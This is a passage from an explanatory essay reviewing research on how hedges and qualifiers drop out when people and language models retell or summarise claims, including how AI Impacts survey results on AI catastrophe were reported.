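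They also tested whether reading the original articles would correct the messages. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches, and in one of them the sixth person read the original articles as well as the latest message. This person distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% in the other branch. The nuclear messages did not become significantly less negative, but a modest improvement could easily go undetected in so few chains. In the University of Warwick's press release, Hills says that information becomes "more resilient" to correction the more people share it. That fits the result for negativity but omits the large drop in distortion.

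Both experiments show that retellers lose content and reshape the rest to fit their views, but neither measured the loss of qualifiers. "May cause cancer" and "causes cancer" would each have counted as one negative statement.

### Keeping the forecast and losing its reliability

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured the loss of qualifiers directly in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*. They recorded forecasts, each about a minute long, of house prices in an American city and the revenue of an American retailer. Each forecast predicted a rise or a fall and sounded either reliable or unreliable. In some recordings, the reliable and unreliable versions differed only in their qualifiers, such as "definitely" or "possibly", and "I am highly confident" or "I am not at all confident". In others, they also differed in the speaker's credentials, evidence and fluency.

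The researchers asked 540 people to listen to a forecast and then record their own version for others. The closer a participant's version came to changing listeners' beliefs as much as the original did, the better their chance of winning $20. Between 87% and 95% of the retellings mentioned the direction of the forecast, depending on who coded them, but only 30% to 45% contained anything about its reliability.

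Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling. Those who heard originals judged the reliable forecasts much more reliable than the unreliable ones. Among those who heard retellings, this gap was about 90% smaller, while the gap between predicted rises and predicted falls was only about 35% smaller.

Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable and unreliable ones seem more reliable. People who heard the originals changed their expectations about twice as much in response to a reliable forecast as to an unreliable one. Retelling cut the influence of reliable forecasts by about half and barely reduced that of unreliable ones, so both kinds had about the same effect.

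Stating confidence as a number didn't solve the problem. In another version, speakers predicted a change of a given size, such as 8%, and said they were either more than 90% confident or only 10% confident. About 45% of retellings included the size of the change, but only 25% included the confidence figure. Listeners again lost about 89% of the difference in reliability. This is discouraging for AI researchers who state probabilities in the hope that people will be less likely to drop them than words like "possibly".

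Graeber and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Importance.** Retellers might have thought that reliability mattered less, but they rated it about as important to their chances of the bonus as the forecast itself. When the researchers explicitly offered to pay for both, listeners still lost 65% of the difference in reliability.
- **Difficulty.** Reliability might be harder to convey. But when participants could choose which of the two would determine their bonus, most chose reliability, because they expected it to be easier.
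- **Forgetting.** Retellers might have forgotten how reliable the forecast was. When asked afterwards, they remembered it about as well as people who had just heard the original.
- **Not thinking of it.** In a final version, text on the recording screen reminded participants to convey both the forecast and its reliability. Reliability then suffered no more than the forecast did.

The researchers concluded that people usually don't think about reliability while speaking. One reason may be that listeners seldom ask about it. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, people requesting information almost never asked how reliable the answer was. Another reason may be that people use the same phrases, such as "maybe" and "I'm quite sure", whatever the subject, which makes it hard to recall which one went with a particular claim.

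This is the best evidence on why qualifiers disappear, but it comes from a single spoken retelling between strangers. Journalists can reread the paper and revise what they write, so the loss in news stories may be smaller. But Graeber and colleagues cite a review by the research organisation RAND, which found that the executive summary of the 2002 US intelligence report on weapons in Iraq left out several qualifiers. *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (2026), a revised version of their paper, puts the loss of reliability at "more than twice" the loss of the claim, while the 2025 version puts it at about three times. The newer wording fits both of their results, since the ratio was about 2.5 in the main experiment and 2.1 when the researchers paid participants for passing on the content.

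People can also lose a hedge by leaving out the whole hedged detail. In *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012), people listened to spontaneous speech containing precise quantities, then retold it to someone else. They were less likely to mention a quantity if the speaker had hedged it. They hadn't forgotten it, because people remembered such details better with a hedge than with the filler word "like". They seem to have treated the hedge as a sign that the detail wasn't reliable enough to repeat. Graeber's participants had less opportunity to leave out the hedged detail, since their task was to pass on the forecast.

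This filter is sensible in conversation, but it can mislead people when the hedged claim is the important one. If a paper reports that an AI system definitely fails at one task and may be dangerous at another, someone retelling it could mention only the failure. Everything they said would be accurate, but the listener wouldn't hear about the possible danger.

### What remains after weeks

Forgetting mattered little in these experiments because participants retold the message within minutes, but people often repeat a claim about AI weeks after reading it. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people store the exact wording of a message separately from its gist, or general meaning, and forget the wording sooner. A reader of Carlsmith's report may soon forget "5% by 2070" and remember only that AI could be catastrophic, or that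 an expert thinks catastrophe unlikely. The theory doesn't predict that every qualifier will fade, because a qualifier such as "nobody really knows" can itself be the gist.

*Stories, statistics, and memory* (2024) reports that stories and statistics both lose influence on beliefs over time, but stories lose it much more slowly and are recalled more accurately. Readers may therefore remember a vivid account of an AI takeover after they have forgotten the probability printed beside it. This is an extrapolation, because the study compared stories with statistics and did not compare a story with its own probability.

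The sleeper effect is a delayed increase in how persuasive a message is. In the 1940s, Carl Hovland and his colleagues found that on some questions American soldiers agreed more with an army film nine weeks after seeing it than five days after. One explanation is that people at first discount a message because of a cue, such as a warning or an untrustworthy source, and later remember the message but no longer connect it with the cue. People could similarly remember a claim but no longer connect it with its caveat.

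The sleeper effect doesn't always appear. Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 meta-analysis found that it was stronger when both the message and the cue made a strong impression at first, when the cue came after the message, and when people were able or motivated to think about the message. Caveats often come after the message, because scientists tend to put them near the end of a paper. But many caveats make little impression, and the classic experiments used cues that undermined the whole message, which is much stronger than limiting a finding to one type of AI system. Unlike a separate caveat, the word "may" is part of the claim, so the reader can't simply detach it.

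Retelling also affects what speakers remember. *Retelling Is Not the Same as Recalling* explains that people shape a retelling to suit their goals and audience, and that the parts they rehearse influence their later memory. A speaker who has given the short version of an argument many times may forget the qualifiers it leaves out.

### "You get about five words"

Another explanation is that a message has to get shorter as its audience grows. Raymond Arnold made this argument in *You Get About Five Words*, a short 2019 essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk. He was writing about how much a group can understand in common when its members need to coordinate.

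Arnold estimates that someone who talks to a colleague for three hours every working day can convey about 4.3 million words a year. Ten people might read a couple of books, or 200,000 words. A hundred people will have read only a few of the same blog posts, and a thousand only one. With thousands of people, he writes, "you have about five words." He warns that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced". One reader pointed out that the title contains the number but not the warning, so people could repeat the number without it.

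The comments on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum version of *You Have About Five Words* include "AI will kill us" and "EA is Talent Constrained" as examples of such compressed messages. Arnold later wrote that members of the movement had misinterpreted the second message after nuanced articles were reduced to a slogan.

Several readers objected. One asked whether a message for 100,000 people would have to be a single word, and noted that millions have read the *Harry Potter* books because they enjoy them. Another thought that at least a thousand effective altruists had a book's worth of reading in common. Others mentioned religions whose members regularly recite or study long texts. Arnold replied that the essay describes what happens when nobody makes a special effort to help a complicated message spread. He also replaced the falling scale with a limit of between two and seven words, based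 on how many items people can hold in mind at once. He advised writers to produce the short version themselves, because otherwise other people will, and may distort it.

The essay gives a plausible account of slogans but no measurements. Its account also fits some qualifiers better than others. A condition or caveat can take a whole sentence, so a writer who is short of space has an obvious reason to cut it, but changing "may" to "will" saves almost no space. The retellings that Graeber and colleagues collected are also evidence against the idea that qualifiers drop out simply for lack of space. The longest tenth were about as long as the originals, yet fewer than 30% of them mentioned reliability. Speakers used the extra words to give more of the arguments for the forecast.

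### Who gains from a stronger or weaker version

Outside the laboratory, people often have reasons to prefer one version of a claim. The table lists motives that six groups could plausibly have because of their positions, but it doesn't show how often they act on them.

| Group | Possible gain from a stronger version | Possible gain from a weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Attention, citations and funding | Less embarrassment if the claim turns out to be wrong |
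| Press offices | Publicity for the institution | Fewer complaints from scientists and the public |
| AI companies | Customers and investors, if the claim is about ability | Less pressure for regulation, if the claim is about danger |
| Campaigners | Urgency, donations and signatures | Credibility with cautious officials |
| Critics of AI risk arguments | An easier claim to refute | Support for the view that the danger is trivial |
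| Editors | A more striking headline | Fewer corrections, or a story about experts playing down a fear |

People on opposite sides of a debate can benefit from dropping the same qualifier. A campaigner may turn "a 5% chance of catastrophe" into "experts warn of catastrophe" to attract support, and a critic may repeat the stronger version because it is easier to ridicule. The critic can also quote the 5% without mentioning that Carlsmith called it a lower bound. When a finding, such as a model's skill at breaking into computers, is evidence of both ability and danger, a company has a motive to stress the finding's limits to regulators and leave them out for customers.

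The belief that exaggeration wins coverage gets little support from the press release studies, but writers who hold it may exaggerate anyway.

Incentives can explain why a particular group drops one qualifier and keeps another, but they can't fully explain why qualifiers drop out. Participants in Graeber's study had no stake in the forecasts, and offering them money to convey how reliable the forecasts were reduced the loss of that information only modestly.

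### Which causes can also weaken a claim

The sleeper effect can only inflate a claim, because it begins with a cue that made people discount the message. A general preference for bad news, if there is one, would also only make dangers look larger. Leaving out hedged details makes the rest of the account sound more certain, but it can make the risk look smaller if those details described the danger.

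The other causes can make a claim sound either stronger or weaker than the original. When people don't think about how reliable a claim is, they leave out the evidence for a well-supported warning as well as the "possibly" in a speculative one. Speakers who reshape a message to fit their views will exaggerate a risk they fear and play down one they dismiss. People who remember only the gist, or who are short of space, can drop "at least" as easily as "at most". Whether incentives favor exaggerating a risk or playing it down depends on who is speaking.

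These causes can make a claim sound either more or less certain, which fits the results of Wührl and colleagues. They found that reports made scientific findings sound less certain almost as often as more certain, though inconsistent judgments of certainty probably produced some of the apparent changes.

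## What do AI systems do to hedges when they rewrite a text?

People who retell a forecast tend to leave out how reliable it is because they don't think of it while speaking. In the few comparisons so far, language models changed the strength of claims more than human writers did, even though a model summarising a paper has the whole text to work from and can be told to keep every qualifier. The models also differ widely from one another, and some soften claims as often as they strengthen them.

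### Summaries that widen a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, mostly abstracts from leading journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. It can turn a result about the people in a study into a statement about a whole category, such as "patients". It can change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample reads as generally true. It can also turn a description into a recommendation.

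According to one abstract, for example, a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two strengths, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The version by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained one of these kinds of broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained one.

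| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the original 20 from these counts to get a rate of overgeneralisation. Their abstract reports that most models overgeneralised even when asked for accuracy, and that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases. But the 26% is DeepSeek's result for the plain request. When the three models were asked for accuracy, their rates ranged from 60% to 73%, so a reader of the abstract would underestimate how often they overgeneralised despite that request.

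Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across all the models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to a significant difference, with 40 broad summaries compared with 20 broad abstracts.

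Three of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. However, these experts were writing for other experts, and the gap might have been smaller if the models had been compared with a university press office.

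Some of these changes would not matter to most readers. For example, the researchers counted a switch from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation. Many of the summaries that overgeneralised still kept a hedge such as "may" or "suggests". In human-written news, too, scope limits seem to disappear more often than hedges.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied the hedges themselves. They call a change in how certain a text sounds, when a model rewrites it with the aim of keeping its meaning, a certainty distortion. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

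δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text).

δ is positive when a rewrite turns "X may cause Y" into "X causes Y", and negative when it does the reverse. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to compare each original with its rewrite. The model received them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which one stated the main finding with more certainty. It then compared them again in the opposite order. If the two answers favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers used comparisons instead of calculating c for each text because earlier classifiers that scored texts one at a time gave almost everything a high score and missed small changes.

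To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people make the same comparisons on 240 pairs. The people agreed with one another only weakly (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the people's average answer, while a typical person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. The judge is therefore a better guide than any one reader is likely to be to how a text sounds to most people, but it is still a rough one.

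Five models then rewrote 397 scientific findings from SPICED, the dataset that Wright and colleagues built, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They either paraphrased the findings or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*, and they either paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for patients. The last two columns of the table show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it.

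| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, for patients | Raised per lowered, findings | Raised per lowered, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
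| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 75%" is the highest in the table and comes from Gemini's news versions. Its statement that most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise certainty than to lower it holds for three of the five models on scientific findings. The other two raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On X-ray sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

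All five models changed certainty more often when writing news than when paraphrasing. Claude and Gemini tended to open with phrases like "Scientists have" and use verbs like "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' "We find". The models may have been imitating journalists, although the same judge found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about these findings. Human judges in the study by Wührl and colleagues recorded changes far more often in similar pairs, so that percentage depends heavily on the method.

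The shift toward greater certainty could arise partly because very tentative sentences have little room to become less certain. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared equal-sized groups of the least and most certain originals. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative scientific findings but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones.

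### Whole documents and larger models

Most users ask for a summary of a document rather than a paraphrase of one sentence. When the five models rewrote or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, a smaller share than for single sentences, but they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For 800 full X-ray reports, the share of changed claims was only 2% to 5%. The researchers had not checked this version of the judge against people in the same way. It could also compare only claims that appeared in both texts, so it did not count hedged claims that a summary left out.

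Models did much worse in a second medical study, *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), which tracked 9,184 expressions such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 clinical documents. Three models (GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) summarised the documents for clinicians or rewrote them for patients. When not specifically told to preserve uncertainty, they kept the original level less than half the time and made about two in five of the expressions definite. Such a change may lead straight to treatment when the original wording might have called for another scan.

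The two studies probably differ so much partly because they counted different things. Du and colleagues favoured documents with many levels of certainty and followed individual expressions. Belem and colleagues included every sentence they could match, and many of those presumably had no hedge to lose.

Larger models don't reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did slightly worse than its smallest version. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed certainty in 69.5% of cases. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it (31% against 15.1%), so the claim that AI makes text sound more certain doesn't hold for that model on this task. The GPT models did best, but the judge was also a GPT model, so the results may be biased in their favour.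 An older classifier ranked the three GPT versions in the same order, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards the whole family.

These are the newest models in any of the studies described here. Developers have since released stronger models, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of them. We can't firmly predict from the older results how the stronger models would do. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generally widened findings more than older ones did, but size and version made no consistent difference to certainty.

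### When one model's output becomes another's input

A news site may use one model to condense a report, and a reader may then ask another to summarise the result. Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first version, but the change to X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share made less certain hardly changed for any model. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so later paraphrases may have had more left to remove, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

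Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, each with 100 calls to a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They instructed the model each time to share "the important parts" of a message with the next AI agent. In their first study, the message was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and they tracked 26 details through 100 separate chains.

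On average, about nine of the 26 details remained in the last version, and the story shrank to around 50 words. The city's name always survived. About half of the hedges disappeared after a single retelling. An instruction to write the last version for a human reader restored almost nothing.

This result rests on two phrases. One is that the budget was "likely to increase", which a councillor argued in opposing the plan. The other is that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", which is hardly a hedge in the usual sense. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims survived without their qualifiers, but the claims they tracked, such as the councillor's objection that the timeline was unrealistic, disappeared as quickly as the qualifiers did. Only 1% of readers tested on the final versions could identify the councillor. In this story, the model often seems to have cut the objection along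 with its hedge, which makes the plan look less controversial but doesn't present a tentative claim as fact.

### Lost hedges and softened boasts

Their second study measured the overall tone of a text. The researchers wrote ten short passages about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same content but different levels of confidence. The most cautious called the link "speculative", and the boldest called it a "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, the passages started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten ended up close to 4.4. The cautious ones gained up to 1.8 points, and the bold ones lost up to 2.6.

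This is compatible with the finding that hedges vanish, because a model that has to pass on only the important parts can cut words like "undeniably" as easily as words like "perhaps". Cutting both makes a cautious text sound surer and a boastful one more modest. The ten passages become hard to tell apart, and a reader at the end of the chain can no longer see which author was guessing and which claimed to have proof. Graeber and colleagues found the same kind of loss after one human retelling.

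The same pull towards the middle might explain why most models in the other study raised certainty more often than they lowered it, if scientists usually write more cautiously than the models do. It can't fully explain this, because Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings that were already among the most confidently stated.

Results are similarly mixed for other kinds of writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave some of them access to a model. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people without strong views may have relied on it more.

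In another part of that study, models edited essays on self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready". Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps", added a condition about when the country would be ready, and wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A count of hedges would show only the removal of "perhaps".

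About 200 human readers in each study also rated the sweetener passages. They found the relayed version of a cautious passage more credible than the original (4.4 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and its level of confidence more appropriate. They responded the same way to a relayed version of a bold passage. Both originals were extreme, so readers may have been reacting to their odd style. Still, the ratings give no sign that readers noticed the missing information about certainty.

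Both studies used one model and texts written for the purpose. Few real messages pass through 100 models, but the length of the chains matters less than it seems because most of the loss of detail in the library story came in the first 20 steps. Earlier chains with smaller models produced a different kind of error. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate news articles into another language and back again, up to 100 times. In one chain that went through Thai, a lorry driver's fine for dropping a load of slabs became compensation paid to a small car.

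### What instructions can fix

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their requests for paraphrases and news versions of scientific findings: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and do not change the certainty. Together these cut the distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but increases still outnumbered decreases. Only the third made them roughly equal.

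Errors that overstate and understate certainty about equally often are better for someone who averages over hundreds of summaries, but they do little for the reader of one. There is still about a 40% chance that the summary has changed the certainty, and the reader can no longer guess in which direction. Explicit instructions didn't fully solve the problem in the clinical documents either.

Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy backfired when they told models not to introduce "any inaccuracies" without mentioning certainty or scope. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Asking models to preserve a specific property, such as certainty, seems safer, though no study has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same task.

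Studies also conflict on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and Mohamed and colleagues found that limiting the temperature reduced factual errors in their translation chains. But Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased certainty distortion in every model. Always choosing the likeliest next word may keep a model closer to the facts of a text while steering it towards the most common phrasing, which often has no hedge. This explanation is a guess, since the three studies used different models and tasks.

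Asking a second model to check the first model's rewrite does not reliably catch overstated claims. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a set of tests on turning papers into policy briefs, leading models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported by the paper.

### Possible causes

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims that fit what they learned in training and weaken the rest. They asked the models how far they supported each scientific finding, and found almost no relation between the answers and the changes in certainty. Shorter outputs did not fully explain the changes either.

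Two other explanations remain open. Models may reproduce the habits of each kind of writing, such as the confident tone of science news. Or the cause may be later training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Belem and colleagues cite evidence that raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and that models come to favour confident wording after such training. That evidence comes from question answering, and nobody has yet shown that it carries over to rewriting. *Generics in science communication* (2026) adds the possibility that training models to rely on scientific sources, to limit misinformation, also makes them too likely to accept broad scientific claims.

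None of these studies used papers about AI risk or tracked what happens to a forecast's probability or conditions. The closest evidence on numbers comes from the library story. Most of its percentages disappeared within a few steps, but readers of the final versions could usually still give the share of residents who supported the plan. A model might therefore keep a paper's main probability and drop the range around it.

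### Caution that is missing from the source

Even a faithful summary can be no more hedged than its source. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) examined 44,946 papers from four leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" were 22.8% less frequent in abstracts written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The average abstract has 177 words, so this is a fall from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

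Jang and colleagues think that researchers' use of language models is a likely cause. Stock phrases such as "existing methods often" became up to ten times as common over the same period, which suggests that researchers used models in their writing. Jang and colleagues also argue that if scientists had simply become bolder, assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" should have become more common, but they did not.

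Models may not have caused the whole decline. An earlier study of the journal *Science* found that hedges were already becoming rarer between 1997 and 2021, mostly before such tools existed. *SciZoom* compares only two periods, so it can't show whether the fall began with ChatGPT or continued an older trend, and it doesn't control for changes in the topics of papers. The fall may also be too large for models alone to explain. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held for these conferences and the other abstracts didn't change, the modified ones would have had to lose nearly every hedge to account for the fall. Models could explain more of it if they were used more heavily at these conferences or if the estimate missed light editing.

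A model that reads only a paper's abstract may also miss caution in the rest of the paper. Paywalls and copyright often keep models from the full text. To test how much this could matter, Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had GPT-OSS 120B read about 14,000 articles from eight journals and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences, the sections differed little.

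Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and he didn't test whether a model with access only to abstracts gives overconfident answers. But his result fits Wright and colleagues' suggestion that scientists may write more boldly in the abstract than elsewhere in a paper. A model that had only Carlsmith's abstract, for example, could correctly report his 5% but not that he considered it a lower bound.

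## What happened to published forecasts of AI catastrophe as they were reported?

The experiments on retelling used messages about house prices, food additives and an invented library renovation. The evidence on AI forecasts comes instead from individual cases, two of which have unusually full public records. One is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. The other is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published in April 2025. In both cases, people usually repeated a number correctly but left out what it measured.

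### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 it invited researchers who had recently published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 15%) responded.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports four questions about catastrophe. Nearly all respondents in 2023 answered the general question. They were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist some day, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

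Respondents in 2023 also received one of three more explicit questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version gave the cause as "future AI advances", and the second as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third used the same cause as the first but added "within the next 100 years".

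| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

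The paper is inconsistent about the last column. Its abstract has "at least a 10% chance", but the section on the explicit questions has "greater than 10%". The abstract must be right, because if 51% of people had answered more than 10% to the control question, the median would have been more than 10% too.

The median probability given for the control question was twice that for AI advances in general. This is odd, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its probability should be no higher. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) suggested that this might be because different people answered the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 results support this explanation. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for AI advances in general and 51% for the control question,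 so the medians were 5% and 10%. A journalist who picks the control question gets a headline figure twice as large from very similar answers.

### "Half of AI researchers"

According to a popular version of the 2022 survey result, half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humanity will go extinct because people fail to control AI. This restates the median answer to the control question, since a median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or more. The popular version keeps the probability and the cause but leaves out who answered, the results of the other questions, and the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

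The claim about "half of AI researchers" was based on answers from 162 people. If AI Impacts had asked another 162 people drawn in the same way, the share could easily have been eight percentage points higher or lower. But when 661 people answered the same question in 2023, the share was 51%, so the estimate from the smaller sample turned out to be about right.

The choice of question mattered more. When researchers were asked in 2022 about AI advances in general, their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. On that question, 48% gave at least a 10% chance, but 25% gave zero, which the popular version omits. The popular version also went out of date quickly. By 2023 the share giving at least 10% on the general question had fallen from 48% to 38%, and the mean had fallen from 14% to 9%. The median was still 5%, so it did not reflect the change.

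Leaving out the words about disempowerment distorts the forecasts most, because it changes the event that researchers were estimating. If people survived but permanently lost all say over what happens, the survey would count that as a catastrophe, though it would not be extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, says her team wanted to include outcomes that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people stay alive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability was for literal extinction, that some evidence suggests it was a small part, and that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

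Grace and colleagues also cite a separate study that asked only about the chance of extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. That study surveyed different people and set a deadline, so its figures can't show how much the broader wording raised the answers in the AI Impacts survey.

### Five per cent of what?

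After the 2023 results came out, the press began repeating a lower number. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that January were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Compared with the popular version of the 2022 result, this makes researchers sound half as worried, although they answered the control question almost the same way both times.

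Other writers use the mean, which is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, gives the result as a "mean 14.4% extinction risk" within 100 years. That keeps the deadline and the word "mean" but omits the median of 5% and the possibility of disempowerment without extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a fuller version in two sentences, with the exact question about AI advances, the median of 5%, the mean of 16.2% and the number of respondents.

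The opposite error is to read a median of 5% as meaning that only 5% of researchers are worried. The median is the middle answer, not a share of people. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The mistake is easy to make because probabilities and shares of people are both percentages, and a short sentence may not have room to explain which one a figure is.

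A writer who wants to reassure readers can also do so with accurate figures from the same survey. In it, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. But almost half of the 68% also gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

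### The critics and Grace's reply

Some AI researchers think the survey itself exaggerated the danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and that some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

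Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the general question, but it can't explain the high numbers, because the three explicit questions didn't include that assumption and produced larger shares of people giving at least 10%. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. A respondent who gives 5% without a mechanism in mind hasn't done anything like Carlsmith's step-by-step calculation, and respondents weren't asked to justify their answers.

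About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 didn't take the survey. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that this is normal. The median response rate in an analysis of 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. The response rate matters less than whether nonrespondents would have answered differently. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

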